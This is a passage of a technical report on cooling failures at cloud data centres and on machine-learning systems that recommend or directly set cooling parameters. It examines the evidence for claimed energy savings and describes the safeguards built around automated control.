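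Most services had recovered by 22:40 that day, but full recovery took until 3 September. Heat had damaged some of the storage hardware. Technicians removed parts one by one to find the faulty ones, then temporarily put some of those back to recover all the data. An automated repair system made things worse by marking some healthy storage machines as unhealthy. Later, a cluster that hosted more than 250,000 databases failed. Microsoft had no well-tested tools for moving databases out of a failing cluster, so engineers moved them by running scripts manually.

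Microsoft revised its account of the role of staffing. In its preliminary review, it wrote that the night team was too small to restart the chillers in time, and it increased the team from three to seven. In its final review, it wrote that the original team would have been large enough if it had gone first to the chillers with the most heat to remove. Microsoft has since adopted that order. It also clarified that other staff had been on site, but only three could reset chillers.

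The later explanation is plausible, because the team restarted the other eight chillers. But it is the company's own judgement about what would have happened, and it does not account for the first hour, when nobody had reached the roof. Michael Hughes, who ran Microsoft's data centres in the region, argued that the software should have restarted the chillers automatically. Microsoft updated its chiller management system to do that.

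John Booth, an energy-efficiency consultant, told DatacenterDynamics that he saw a basic design flaw and that the voltage dip should have triggered the backup generators. Generators alone might not have prevented the failure, because they take several seconds to start and a dip can end in a fraction of a second. Keeping the chillers' controls powered through the dip would probably help more. Ron Davis, a vice president at the Uptime Institute, told the publication about a similar incident he had been involved in, where spare equipment failed to start and the water quickly became too warm for the chillers.

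### Google in the Netherlands, July 2026

Almost three years later, a voltage drop of three milliseconds caused a very similar failure at a data centre that another company operated for Google. Google Cloud (2026) published an unusually detailed timeline of the failure. The disturbance tripped the breakers on both power feeds, and one of the two backup power systems failed to take over. The controller for the chillers also went offline, so it did not signal the water pumps to restart. The chillers still had power, but they shut down because no water was flowing through them. The site's second cooling system was unavailable because of construction work.

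| Time after the voltage drop | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 min | The chiller controller went offline and the pumps stopped |
| 8 min | Monitoring of the storage equipment raised a high-temperature alert |
| 41 min | Alerts showed network switches above 60 °C |
| 1 h 8 min | Six storage clusters shut down automatically |
| 1 h 20 min | Google's engineers received an alert about the hall temperature |
| 2 h 5 min | The hall reached 44 °C |
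| 2 h 35 min | Staff began to shut down servers and network devices |
| 3 h 31 min | Staff had shut down every device they could still reach |
| 4 h 41 min | The cooling had recovered and the hall was back to normal |

The first temperature alert came within minutes, but it went to people responsible for one storage product. The engineers handling the power failure heard about the hall temperature 72 minutes later. By then all six storage clusters were off. Staff did not begin the wider shutdown until half an hour after the hall passed its safe limit.

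The hall took about two hours to reach 44 °C, much longer than Lin and colleagues' model would suggest for a complete loss of cooling. One row of servers had lost power and stopped producing heat, which would have slowed the warming a little. Google did not publish the size of the hall or its load, so the rest of the difference is hard to explain.

The facility's staff eventually restored the cooling by switching the pumps from automatic to manual control. They then connected a portable battery supply to the chiller controllers. This fix is cheap because a controller uses far less power than the chiller it runs. Google also planned to review the backup arrangements for the pump controls, set earlier temperature alerts, and improve the software that automatically shuts down servers when a hall heats up quickly. Automatic shutdown would remove the delay while people decide, but a false alarm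 could then shut down servers in a hall with no cooling fault.

### AWS Northern Virginia, May 2026

The overheating at an AWS data centre in Northern Virginia lasted much longer than the failures in Tokyo, Sydney and the Netherlands, but AWS has revealed far less about it. According to AWS's status updates, which IsDown's *Outage in Amazon AI* (2026) reproduces, the first failures occurred at 4:20 pm Pacific time on 7 May. Servers shut down automatically when they passed their temperature limits. AWS wrote that its monitoring alerted engineers within minutes. It first told customers of a problem at 5:25 pm and reported rising temperatures in a single data centre half an hour later.

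By 8:06 pm AWS had moved traffic for most of its services to other zones, but it warned that restoring cooling was taking longer than expected. It restored power to some of the equipment by 9:12 pm and brought the rest back in stages as more cooling became available, so that the restarted servers would not overheat again. Cooling returned to its earlier capacity at 1:50 pm the next day, according to the statement quoted in Zero Tech Blog's *Amazon reveals the cause of the May 2026 AWS outage* (2026). That was 21.5 hours after the first failures, and a small number of virtual servers and storage volumes were still not working.

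The outage stopped trading on the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase for more than five hours, according to ITPro's *The AWS outage explained*. The derivatives exchange CME also had problems during the same period. CME attributed them only to "essential maintenance" and did not say whether AWS was involved, according to The Next Web's *AWS was hit by overheating in northern Virginia*.

AWS did not explain why the cooling failed, despite the title of Zero Tech Blog's article. It attributed the outage to a "thermal event resulting in a loss of power", which describes what happened to the servers. In July 2026, AWS's public list of full reports on its most serious outages had no entry for this one. The company appears not to have published a cause since.

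Broken equipment or a shortage of cooling capacity would explain the long recovery better than a controller that needed a reset, but this is a guess. The Next Web suggested that dense AI servers may have contributed, since the region had added many of them over the previous year. AWS has neither confirmed this nor ruled it out.

### Frankfurt, London and other cases

AWS had another control system failure in Frankfurt on 10 June 2021, which disabled several air handlers in one availability zone, according to a company statement quoted by Petri. The failure began at 1:24 pm Pacific time. AWS restored the network a little over three hours later, and the temperature was back to normal by 5:19 pm.

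A second safety system, fire suppression, delayed the repair in Frankfurt. It discharged although there was no fire, and staff could not enter the building to restart the equipment. According to DatacenterDynamics' *AWS Frankfurt shuts down when safety systems evacuate staff block access*, only smoke should have set the system off, and AWS disabled it until it could find out why it had discharged. Any recovery plan that depends on staff resetting equipment by hand, as in Tokyo and Sydney, works only if they can reach the equipment.

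The London failures of 19 July 2022 happened during a record heatwave. Google noticed a cooling problem in one building at about 2:20 pm. Its engineers tried for several hours to fix it, but at 6 pm they shut down the affected part of the zone to protect the machines. The outdoor temperature stayed above 35 °C well into the evening. In the incident report quoted by ITPro's *Google shut down data centre due to multiple cooling failures*, Google blamed a simultaneous failure of several redundant cooling systems, combined with extraordinary heat outdoors. The journalist Behr pointed out that Google did not explain why those systems had failed. Oracle also shut down some of its London machines that day and blamed "unseasonal temperatures", according to The Verge Today's *Google cloud oracle servers outage uk cooling failure*.

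Very hot weather reduces the capacity of a cooling plant, because chillers and towers have to release heat into warmer air. It also affects all of a site's units at once, so a spare chiller helps less than usual. The heatwave is therefore a reasonable explanation for part of the London failures, but not all of them, since other data centres in the city stayed open.

Backup power for fans can create a new way for them all to fail together. This happened in an earlier outage at an Azure data centre in Japan that a contractor ran for Microsoft. The uninterruptible power supply fed all of the air handlers, and they all stopped when it failed, according to Data Center Knowledge's *Data Center Cooling Outage Disrupts Azure Cloud in Japan*. Some of the servers then shut down automatically.

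AI data centres have had cooling failures too. On 20 November 2026, CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI, turned off some servers in one zone to reduce heat after a cooling problem. CoreWeave was still investigating when outages.live's *CoreWeave* (2026) recorded the incident. None of the operators' accounts in this section describes what happened to liquid-cooled chips after a pump failure, so they cannot be used to confirm the laboratory estimates of a few seconds.

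### Why the spare equipment failed too

Every site with a detailed public report had spare equipment or a backup mode, but in each case something disabled the main system and the backup together. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, and it is why the number of spare units can be a poor guide to safety.

Suppose each of five chillers has a 10% chance of failing to restart after a voltage dip. If the failures are independent, all five will fail together in only one dip out of 100,000 (0.1 to the fifth power). But if the failures come from a flaw in the control logic that all five share, they could all fail in one dip out of ten. The chillers in Sydney behaved much more like the second case.

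A Google data centre in London lost power on 20 October 2026. Google Cloud (2026) traced the failure to the programmable logic controllers (PLCs) that were supposed to start the site's generators, not to the cooling. The site normally had two live grid feeds, but staff had opened the breaker on feed B for repairs, so feed A was carrying the whole load when an underground cable fault cut it off.

The sensors for feed B were on the grid side of the open breaker, so they still detected a normal voltage even though none of that power could reach the building. The main PLC therefore did not start the generators. The standby PLC did not start them either, because it used the same logic and sensors. Staff tried to move the load to another supply remotely, but the PLC blocked the change for the same reason. The batteries ran out about seven minutes after the grid failure.

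Staff switched the site to a standby grid connection, which restored power almost an hour after the outage began. Google then had the PLCs changed to check breaker positions as well as voltage. It also updated the emergency procedures, had the site's staff practise them twice a shift, and had a second team check the PLC code at new sites.

The PLCs in London worked as programmed, but their rules did not cover the case where a breaker was open for maintenance. A test with both feeds connected would not have revealed the problem. The site in the Netherlands was also in an unusual state when the voltage dropped, because its second cooling system was out of use. Operators therefore need to test their safeguards with parts of the plant out of service, as well as in normal operation.

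### Whether a learned optimiser has caused an outage

In their accounts of these outages, no operator blamed a learned optimiser. Where operators found a cause in the controls, it was conventional software or hardware, such as the supplier's code in Tokyo, the pump signals in Sydney and the chiller controller in the Netherlands. This is some evidence that ordinary automation causes more of the known failures than learned optimisers do, but it doesn't show that learned optimisers have never contributed to one.

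Operators explain only some of their outages. AWS promises a full public report only when an outage has a broad and significant effect on customers. Its list of these reports includes the 2019 Tokyo failure but not the failures in Frankfurt and Northern Virginia, or a smaller overheating incident in Tokyo in February 2021. IsDown's *Outage in AWS* preserves the status messages from the 2021 incident.

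The first statements after an outage rarely contain enough detail to identify the software at fault. On the day of the 2019 failure, AWS mentioned only a control system failure that had disabled several redundant cooling systems, according to the text preserved in Elastic's *AWS Network connectivity issues within ap-northeast-1* (2019). The bug, the failed purge and the unresponsive PLCs became public two days later. The public explanation for the Frankfurt outage never gave much more detail than "failure of a control system", which could refer to almost any kind of software.

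Even a detailed report could omit an optimiser's contribution to a failure. An optimiser that had raised the water temperature would have shortened the ride-through time and brought the chillers closer to lockout. The operator would probably still name the voltage dip as the cause, because the dip started the failure. Outsiders would need to know the setpoints before the dip, and what they would have been under the ordinary rules, to judge the optimiser's part. The operators included neither in their accounts of the failures in Tokyo, Sydney and the Netherlands.

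There are also no public figures for how many data centres let learned optimisers control equipment directly, or for how long they have done so. Without these figures, nobody can compare the failure rate of these systems with that of conventional control. Even if 100 data centres had run them for a year without an outage, the true rate could still be as high as about three outages per 100 data centres a year, at the 95% confidence level.

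## Models that recommend cooling setpoints to operators

In *The impact of AI on data center operations (Part I)*, Smolaks, O'Brien and Bizo (2024) expected most machine-learning systems in data centres to stay in advisory mode for the next few years. Software from the Dutch start-up Coolgradient works this way at 18 data centres run by Digital Realty. It might suggest reducing the load on an overworked chiller or changing a valve setting or fan speed, and staff then make the change. The company claims to save 3,360 MWh a year at a 20 MW site, about 1.9% of what the site would use in a year at full power.

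### From sensor readings to a list of settings

A large data centre has thousands of sensors that constantly produce readings. Google was already calculating its PUE every 30 seconds in 2014, according to its *Better data centers through machine learning*. The software first lines up the readings in time and discards those from broken sensors or maintenance shutdowns. It then combines the rest into a smaller set of figures, such as the average speed of all the pumps. Gaps in the sensor network limit what any model can learn. *The intelligent loop* (Talib, 2025) recommends temperature, pressure and flow sensors along the chilled-water pipes, ideally one set for every five to ten racks.

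The cleaned data go into a model whose inputs are conditions that operators cannot control, such as the weather and the server load, and settings that they can change, such as a water temperature or the number of chillers running. The model predicts energy use or PUE. Other models predict the temperatures and pressures that would result from the same settings.

The software then searches for the best settings it can find:

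minimise E(u, w), subject to T(u, w) ≤ T_max and P_min ≤ P(u, w) ≤ P_max

Here u stands for the settings, w for the weather and load, E for predicted energy use, and T and P for predicted temperature and pressure. The simplest search tries every combination of settings on a grid. Six settings with ten possible values each give a million combinations, so software for larger plants usually follows the slope of predicted energy use towards a minimum instead.

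A search like this tends to select settings for which the model is wrong. If the model underestimates energy use or temperature for some unusual combination of settings, that combination will look better than it is. Designers can reduce the risk by setting T_max somewhat below the real limit and by rejecting settings that differ too much from those in the training data.

The operator sees the result as a short list. In this example, the values are invented:

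| Setting | Now | Proposed | Predicted change in power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooling-tower water temperature | 18 °C | 20 °C | −50 kW |
| Cooling towers running | 4 | 5 | −15 kW |
| Water pump speed | 70% | 75% | +12 kW |

The model's temperature check applies only to these three changes together. If an operator accepted the warmer water but rejected the faster pumps, there would be no extra flow to compensate for the weaker cooling, and the software would have to repeat its search with the pump speed fixed.

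Operators also need to know why the software proposes a change. Talib recommends showing how much each input contributed to a prediction, and warns that operators may otherwise limit the software to giving advice or turn off its automation.

### An early model of PUE

The engineer Jim Gao built one of the first such models at Google and described it in 2014 in *Machine Learning Applications for Data Center Optimization*. It was a neural network, a mathematical function made of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results, and passes the sum through an S-shaped curve. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the squared difference between the predicted and measured PUE, plus a small penalty that discourages large weights.

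Gao's network had five hidden layers of 50 units each and took 19 inputs. Two inputs measured the electrical load of the servers and network equipment, and six described the weather, including wind direction. The other eleven described the cooling plant: how many pumps, towers, chillers and dry coolers were running, how fast the pumps turned, and the main water temperatures. Gao advised against using cold-aisle temperature as an input, because it results from the other settings.

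The data consisted of 184,435 samples taken at five-minute intervals over about two years. Gao trained the network on 70% of them and used the rest for validation and testing. On the test data, the predicted PUE differed from the measured PUE by 0.004 on average. For a site with 10 MW of computing, that is an error of 40 kW in total power.

This error is probably lower than the model's error would be in use. Gao shuffled the samples before dividing them into training and test sets, to avoid favouring older or newer data. But conditions barely change in five minutes, so most test samples would have had a nearly identical sample in the training data. Testing on months left out of the training data would have been harder, and closer to how an operator would use the model.

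Gao also tested the model's prediction that warmer water from the cooling towers would reduce PUE by about 0.005 at a real plant. Google raised the temperature of the water supplied to the server floor by 3 °F (1.7 °C) for three weeks and compared the results with those from a year and a half at the lower temperature, under similar load and humidity. PUE fell by about the predicted amount when the towers worked alone, but not when the chillers were also running. The saving was only slightly larger than the model's average error for a single reading, so the comparison needed weeks of data.

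The model also helped staff find a metering error and adjust to a temporary drop in server load. Some of Google's new gas meters reported in the wrong units, which staff noticed because measured PUE was 0.02 to 0.1 higher than predicted whenever the site burned gas. On another occasion, Google had to move about 40% of a site's server traffic elsewhere for several days of electrical work. Staff used simulations and their own experience to choose new settings for the lighter load, which lowered PUE by about 0.02 compared with the previous settings.

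Gao warned that the model was less accurate where it had little data, such as at PUE values above 1.14. This is a bigger problem for recommendation than for prediction, because the best settings may be ones that staff have rarely tried. Gao also acknowledged that PUE is a ratio and does not measure a site's total energy use. A model trained on it can therefore recommend settings that make the server fans work harder, as in the example at the start of the report.

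### DeepMind's recommendation system

Two years later, *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%* (Evans and Gao, 2016) described a system that could recommend actions and check them. It used three ensembles, or groups of neural networks whose predictions are combined. One predicted the average future PUE. The other two predicted the temperature and pressure in the data centre over the next hour, and the system used these predictions to reject actions that would break the plant's operating limits.

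The limits on temperature and pressure were the main advance over Gao's earlier model. A model that predicts only power usage effectiveness (PUE) can't show whether an energy-saving setting will overheat the servers. A one-hour forecast is long enough to show many of the slower effects of a new water temperature. The forecast does not protect a data hall against a sudden loss of cooling, because such a loss can cause overheating within minutes and the system predicted only the effects of its own actions.

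DeepMind tested the recommendations at a working data centre. Evans and Gao published a graph of a typical day on which staff started using the recommendations and later stopped. PUE dropped sharply when they started, stayed low, and rose again when they stopped. Evans and Gao wrote that the system had cut cooling energy by 40%, which reduced the site's "PUE overhead" by 15%, and had produced the lowest PUE the site had recorded.

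Near the beginning, the article describes a cut of "up to" 40%, which would make 40% the best result. Later, it describes the system as achieving a 40% cut "consistently", which would make 40% a typical result. The article gives no average over a longer period that would settle the question.

### What the 15% refers to

PUE overhead is the part of PUE above 1.0. Evans and Gao did not give the PUE of the test site. The nearest dated figure for Google is the fleet average of 1.12 in 2013, from Gao's paper. At that PUE, a site with 10 MW of computing would have 1.2 MW of overhead. Cutting the overhead by 15% would save 0.18 MW. If that saving is 40% of the cooling power, cooling must have used 0.45 MW to begin with:

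| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Computing equipment | 10.00 MW | 10.00 MW |
| Cooling | 0.45 MW | 0.27 MW |
| Other overhead | 0.75 MW | 0.75 MW |
| Total | 11.20 MW | 11.02 MW |
| PUE | 1.12 | 1.102 |

The total falls by 1.6%, which is about a ninth of 15% but still a worthwhile saving for a company that uses as much electricity as Google.

Some accounts confused the two. Silicon UK reported that the overall PUE of each data centre could fall by up to 15%. A 15% cut from 1.12 would give a PUE of 0.95, which is impossible because the minimum is 1.0.

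A 40% cut in cooling energy would save 15% of a site's total energy only if cooling used 37.5% of the total, which means a PUE of at least 1.6. Google's fleet average was already down to 1.21 in 2008, so even a less efficient test site would not plausibly have saved that much.

### Why outsiders cannot check the result

Evans and Gao promised to explain their method in an "upcoming publication". Their article leaves out the site, the length of the test, how many recommendations staff applied, and any adjustment for weather and load. These omissions matter because PUE changes during the day even if nobody touches the settings. The sharp changes in the graph when the recommendations started and stopped are good evidence that the system did something useful. But one day's graph can't establish a yearly saving, and the article doesn't give enough detail for an outside team to repeat the test.

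Jadhav and Liu (2026), in *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center*, wrote that a 2018 paper had criticised DeepMind's result for its lack of peer review and reproducibility. That paper, *Data center cooling using model-predictive control* by Lazic, Lu and colleagues, contains no such criticism. Lazic, Lu and colleagues, who worked at Google, wrote that DeepMind had "demonstrated" the improvement.

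But Lazic and colleagues cited only Gao's 2014 paper as a source for DeepMind's work. This suggests that no fuller account was available when they wrote. One peer reviewer complained that they had neither described DeepMind's work properly nor compared their results with it, according to the reviews published by NIPS (2018), the machine-learning conference that accepted their paper.

Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) notes that DeepMind's 40% figure is still the industry's best-known benchmark. It also warns that published savings are not always comparable and may be a poor guide to what another operator could achieve. The warning seems to apply to DeepMind's figure, which came from one company's unusually well-instrumented plant.

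### Estimating avoidable energy after the fact

Newer studies publish far more detail. In *Machine Learning Guided Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (January 2026), Jadhav and Liu analysed public data from the supercomputer Frontier for 2023. The data give its power, water temperatures and flows every ten minutes, and 49,869 records remained after cleaning.

Jadhav and Liu first trained a model to predict the plant's "accessory power", the power that pumps, fans and other supporting equipment use. The model consists of many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before it. It is "physics-guided" because they built in some known physics. For example, it can never predict that accessory power will fall when the heat load or the water flow rises and everything else stays the same. Its average error on test data was 0.026 MW, about 4% of the actual power.

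They then compared the prediction with the measured power in each interval:

excess power = measured power − predicted power, or zero if this is negative

Jadhav and Liu found that the excess came to 85.2 MWh over the year, worth about $5,100 at their assumed electricity price. They then tested small changes to the settings in every past interval. The software could make the supply water up to 1.5 °C warmer and cut the flow by up to 10%, and it rejected any change that broke limits on temperature, flow or heat removal. They concluded that such changes could have saved 82.1 MWh, or 96% of the excess. After they removed proposals that were too small, too frequent or too far from normal operation, 1,791 remained. Those would have saved 13.4 MWh, worth about $810, or 45 cents per proposal.

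Even these modest figures are doubtful. If a model's errors average out to zero, its positive errors add up to half of the total absolute error. The average absolute error here was about 0.021 MW across the training and test data. Half of that, over the 8,311 hours of records, is about 86 MWh, almost exactly the reported excess. Some of the errors may reflect real waste, but the method can't separate waste from an imperfect model. It also misses habitual waste. If the pumps ran too fast all year, the model's predictions would already include the extra power.

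The 96% figure has a similar problem. Jadhav and Liu calculated each saving by subtracting the predicted power under the new settings from the measured power under the old ones. This method would count the whole excess in an interval as a saving even if the proposal changed nothing. Comparing two predictions, one with the change and one without it, would have been better.

Jadhav and Liu argued that the claimed saving of 82.1 MWh was about six times the possible error, which they put at 13 MWh if the model were consistently wrong in one direction. But a constant error of 0.026 MW over 8,311 hours would add up to about 216 MWh, far more than the claimed saving. The model's errors averaged close to zero, so the true uncertainty is probably much smaller than 216 MWh. Nobody applied the proposals to the plant, so there is no measured saving to compare with the estimate.

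### A digital twin of the same plant

In March 2026, Jadhav and Liu published their second study of Frontier. They used the same year of records, but this time they built a digital twin, a simulation of a particular plant that engineers adjust to match its measurements. The twin calculates temperatures and energy use from physical equations, so it can estimate the effect of settings that the plant has never used.

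Frontier's main water circuit has three active branches. One carries about 63% of the heat but gets only about half of the water, so it reaches the temperature limit first. The limit on the water leaving the racks was 42 °C in the study, 3 °C below the manufacturer's maximum. The least flow that satisfies it is:

minimum flow = Q ÷ (f × c × (42 − T_supply))

Q is the heat in the busiest branch, f is that branch's share of the flow, c is the heat that a kilogram of coolant absorbs per degree, and T_supply is the temperature of the water going in. With 9 MW of heat in total, a supply temperature of 20.1 °C and the study's c of 3.5 kJ, the minimum flow is about 148 kg/s. The plant's actual average was 257 kg/s.

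Pump power rises with roughly the cube of the flow, so pumping too much water wastes a lot of power. The median flow is 1.5 times the minimum in the body of the paper but 2.9 times in the abstract. The lower figure fits the paper's other results better. Jadhav and Liu attribute the excess to running the pumps at fixed speeds, one for winter and a much higher one for summer.

They calculated the savings for three strategies, relative to 1,814 MWh a year of pump and fan energy:

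| Strategy | Saving | Energy saved per year |
|---|---|---|
| Change the flow only | 20.4% | 370 MWh |
| Change the flow and supply temperature freely | 30.1% | 546 MWh |
| Change both, but only gradually | 27.8% | 505 MWh |

The second strategy uses more pump energy than the first but saves more energy overall, because warmer water allows the cooling-tower fans, which use 73% of the total, to run more slowly. The third limits changes to 50 kg/s in flow and 1 °C in temperature every ten minutes, to protect the pipes and heat exchangers.

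Jadhav and Liu call the difference between the last two strategies the "implementability gap". It is 2.3 percentage points, so the gradual version keeps 92.4% of the ideal saving. The gap is a useful measure of how quickly the equipment can follow the recommendations, but not of whether people can, because the calculation assumes that the plant adopts new settings every ten minutes all year.

The saving of 505 MWh is about six times the 82.1 MWh that the January study gave as a practical upper limit for the same plant and year. This is partly because the twin compares the plant with a physical minimum, so it counts habitual over-pumping as waste. The result also depends heavily on the pump and fan equations. If pump power rises with the square of the flow instead of the cube, the saving from the gradual strategy falls to 21.3%. Jadhav and Liu describe their fan savings as right in direction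 but not exact.

In validation, the twin predicted the temperature of the returning water to within about 0.6 to 0.9 °C. This is weak evidence of how well it would predict new conditions, because the heat values it used came from those same temperatures. The people who compiled the records calculated the heat by assuming that each kilogram of coolant absorbs 3.709 kJ per degree. Jadhav and Liu converted the heat back into temperatures using 3.5 kJ, and that 6% difference accounts for most of the error.

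They also discarded records with a heat load above 15 MW as inconsistent, although they give the plant's range as 8 to 28 MW. If this cut-off applied to the whole plant, it removed the busiest periods, when overheating is most likely.

As with the January study, nobody has applied these recommendations to Frontier, and Jadhav and Liu list a pilot as future work. Control methods in this field often go untested on real equipment. In *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers*, Ullah, Begum and Ullah (2026) classified 28 studies of control methods and found that 18 had tested them only in simulation, while five had used physical hardware or a working data centre. One person classified the studies from their abstracts, so the counts are approximate, but some mistakes would not change the overall pattern.

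### What advisory mode costs

Google's operators found the 2016 system laborious to use, but told DeepMind that it had taught them new practices, such as spreading the cooling load across more equipment. Results from Gao's earlier model also supported doing this with cooling towers. If five towers share the work of four, each fan can turn 20% slower. Because fan power is proportional to the cube of speed, the five fans together use about 36% less power than the four did.

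Once staff have learned some lessons from a model's recommendations, they can apply them without further advice. But most of the recommendations from Google's system depended on current conditions, and operators said that carrying them out took "too much operator effort and supervision". Partly in response, Google let the system control cooling directly, a change DeepMind announced in August 2018.

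Labour cost is easy to underestimate because each review is short. A system that proposes new settings every ten minutes produces 144 proposals a day. At two minutes each, the reviews would take almost five hours, not counting the time to make the changes. At the electricity price in the January study, the twin's best practical strategy would save about $30,000 a year, or 58 cents per proposal. If an operator costs $60 an hour, a two-minute review costs $2, more than three times the saving. A larger or less efficient plant would save more per proposal, but the operator would still have to review proposals throughout the day.

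Reviewing settings less often saves labour but makes them less efficient, because an operator who will not return for several hours has to choose a setting that is safe for the highest load expected in that time. In the Frontier example, the plant needs about 148 kg/s of water for 9 MW of heat, but about 198 kg/s if the heat might rise to 12 MW before the next review. By the cube rule, the lower flow would use 81% less pump power than the plant's average flow, while the higher flow would use 54% less. Allowing for the higher load therefore loses a third of the pump saving, even if the load never rises.

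A recommendation can also become unsafe if operators apply it late. Warming the water may be safe at 6 am but unsafe by noon, after the weather and the load have changed. Advisory software should give each proposal an expiry time and recalculate the proposal just before anyone applies it. People also make errors when they copy settings into a control system. Google's team said in a statement quoted by IT Brief Australia that automation had allowed smaller and more frequent adjustments with fewer mistakes.

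How much an operator loses by staying in advisory mode depends on how quickly the best settings change. Frontier's pumps have only two seasonal speeds, so staff could probably get much of the pump saving by revising the flow once a day, with a margin for busy periods. Advice also suits planned work, as when Google's staff prepared for days of lighter load. Advisory mode is least suitable for a plant whose load swings within minutes, because staff would have to either review the settings constantly or accept ones that waste energy most of the time.

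## Letting software change the setpoints itself, and the safeguards around it

Google's operators had found that carrying out the software's 2016 recommendations took a lot of work, and they asked whether it could achieve similar savings by making the changes itself. Google and DeepMind then built a version that made the changes directly. By August 2018, when DeepMind described it, this version was controlling the cooling at several Google data centres. DeepMind's description is short, but related patents and a later paper give some further details.

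### One five-minute cycle

Every five minutes, the system sends a snapshot of readings from thousands of sensors to Google's cloud, where neural networks predict how different combinations of settings would affect future energy use and temperature. The software discards combinations that would break a safety limit, then chooses the remaining one with the lowest predicted energy use. It sends these settings back to the data centre, where the local control system checks them against its own limits before applying them.

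There are billions of possible combinations of settings, so the software has to narrow them down. In the similar system that Luo and colleagues tested in two commercial buildings, the software had about a minute to choose. It ruled out forbidden values as it built each combination and scored at most 100,000 combinations, most of them small changes from the current settings.

Between cycles, the local controllers hold the last setpoints they received. A hall can overheat less than five minutes after losing its cooling, so the equipment on site has to respond first to a sudden failure.

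The same prediction software can advise operators or control the plant directly. *Optimizing Data Center Controls Using Neural Networks* (Evans, Gao and colleagues, 2020), a DeepMind patent filed in January 2017, describes sending the chosen settings either to a person or straight to the control system. Direct control therefore needed little change to the model, and most of the new work was in making the connection to the plant safe.

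Some of the software's choices surprised the staff. Dan Fuenffinger, a Google data centre operator, said the software had learned to use winter weather to make colder water than normal, which reduced the energy needed for cooling. In Trellis' *Why Google is ready to entrust energy management to AI*, Jim Gao said it had also suggested reducing the water flow where engineers would normally have increased it.

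### The rise from 12% to 30%

DeepMind reported that cooling was 12% more efficient when direct control began, and about 30% more efficient nine months later, compared with historical performance before the software took control. It measured efficiency in kilowatts per ton, the power a plant uses for each ton of cooling (about 3.5 kW of heat removal). The example site in the previous section used 0.45 MW for cooling and 11.2 MW in total, so a 30% cut in cooling power would save 0.135 MW, or 1.2% of the site's electricity.

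DeepMind attributed the improvement to an increase in training data, from about 12 million examples to more than 80 million. More data probably helped, but the graph runs from September 2017 to July 2018, so the later figures also include a winter, when cold air reduces the energy needed for cooling. The graph plots a trailing twelve-month figure, and DeepMind did not explain how it calculated one for a system that had been running for only nine months, or whether it adjusted for weather.

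It is also unclear whether the historical baseline includes months when staff were following the earlier system's recommendations, which Google (2016) had announced cut cooling energy by up to 40%. If it does, the 30% came on top of some of that earlier saving, but if it doesn't, direct control saved less than the recommendations did at their best. A smaller saving would not be surprising, because DeepMind had restricted the new system to a narrower range of settings for safety and planned to widen it later.

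Luo and colleagues made a fairer comparison in their two buildings. For three months at each site, they alternated daily between their software and the conventional rules. They discarded the first two hours after each handover and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads. The software used 9% less energy in one building and 13% less in the other. Its savings also grew over time, which the team suggested might be due to more data, software fixes or cooler autumn weather. Any of these could also explain part of Google's improvement.

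### How widely Google uses it

In 2018, Gao told Trellis that the system was "currently live in multiple Google data centers" and that Google planned to extend it to more. Google does not appear to have published the number of sites, then or since. In 2022, Luo and colleagues, many of whom worked at DeepMind or Google, cited the system as earlier work but gave no count either.

The company's engineers kept seeking patents. *Integrating machine learning into control systems for industrial facilities*, a patent by Fuenffinger, Schwabacher and colleagues (2023), describes a way of connecting such software to a plant. The patent shows that the inventors thought the design worth protecting, but it is not evidence of wider use.

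Data Centre Magazine (2026) reports that DeepMind's networks have run across Google's global fleet since 2016. This conflicts with Gao's statement that the system was still spreading in 2018. The magazine also wrongly describes the 15% cut in PUE overhead as an improvement in overall PUE, so its account is not reliable evidence of how many sites use the system. Google may well have extended direct control to most of its fleet, but public sources don't confirm this.

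### Whether it is reinforcement learning

DeepMind's 2018 description of Google's system never uses the term reinforcement learning (RL), which means learning a rule for choosing actions from the rewards that followed earlier actions. Many other accounts do call the system RL, including *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (2024). The patent by Evans and colleagues describes networks that learn from past records to predict a data centre's PUE some time later, for example after an hour, which on its own is ordinary prediction.

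The best evidence for the label is a 2022 paper in which Luo and colleagues wrote that their "core RL algorithm" was similar to the one controlling the cooling in Google's data centres. DeepMind staff helped write the paper, which makes the statement more credible, though the two algorithms may still differ.

Whether the system that Luo and colleagues tested counts as reinforcement learning (RL) depends partly on the definition. Networks predict the result of each combination of settings, the software applies the best one, and the outcome goes into the next round of training. This fits a broad definition of RL, but the software does not start from nothing and learn by trial and error, as many readers would assume from the term.

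For safety, it matters more whether the software deliberately tries settings whose effects it can't predict well. Doing so produces useful data but makes mistakes more likely. Evans and colleagues' patent allows for it, and Luo and colleagues' software did it in 5% of its decisions. DeepMind has not said whether Google's system did the same in working data centres, but the safeguard that removes low-confidence actions suggests that any such experiments were limited.

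### What each safeguard does

DeepMind listed eight safeguards, some of which overlap. It described each in only a sentence or so, so the details below come mostly from the patents and from Luo and colleagues' similar system.

One safeguard removes settings that the models are unsure about. Evans and colleagues describe training several networks on different random samples of the same records. The networks tend to agree about familiar settings and disagree about unfamiliar ones. Luo and colleagues used ten networks and, for each upper limit, kept a combination of settings only if:

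average prediction + standard deviation of the predictions ≤ limit

Suppose the limit on server inlet temperature is 27 °C. A combination with a predicted peak of 26.2 °C and a standard deviation of 0.3 °C passes, because the sum is 26.5 °C. Another has a lower predicted peak of 25.8 °C but a standard deviation of 1.5 °C, so it fails at 27.3 °C. This safeguard catches unreliable predictions, provided that the networks' predictions differ when they are wrong. Networks trained on data from the same faulty sensor could all make the same wrong prediction.

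The software also checks its choice against a list of limits written by the operators. Luo and colleagues used 59 limits on settings and 24 on the resulting conditions, such as temperatures. Software can guarantee that a setting stays within its limit, but it can only predict whether a temperature will. The check catches forbidden settings if the list is correct and complete.

The local control system then makes its own check. *Integrating Machine Learning into Control Systems* (2020), an earlier patent application in the same family as Fuenffinger and colleagues' patent, describes a method for receiving settings from a machine-learning system and deciding whether to adopt them. A local check can catch a bug in the cloud software, a corrupted message or an outdated limit in the cloud, but it needs a working controller and correct local limits. If engineers copied the cloud and local limits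 from the same document, an error in that document would pass both checks.

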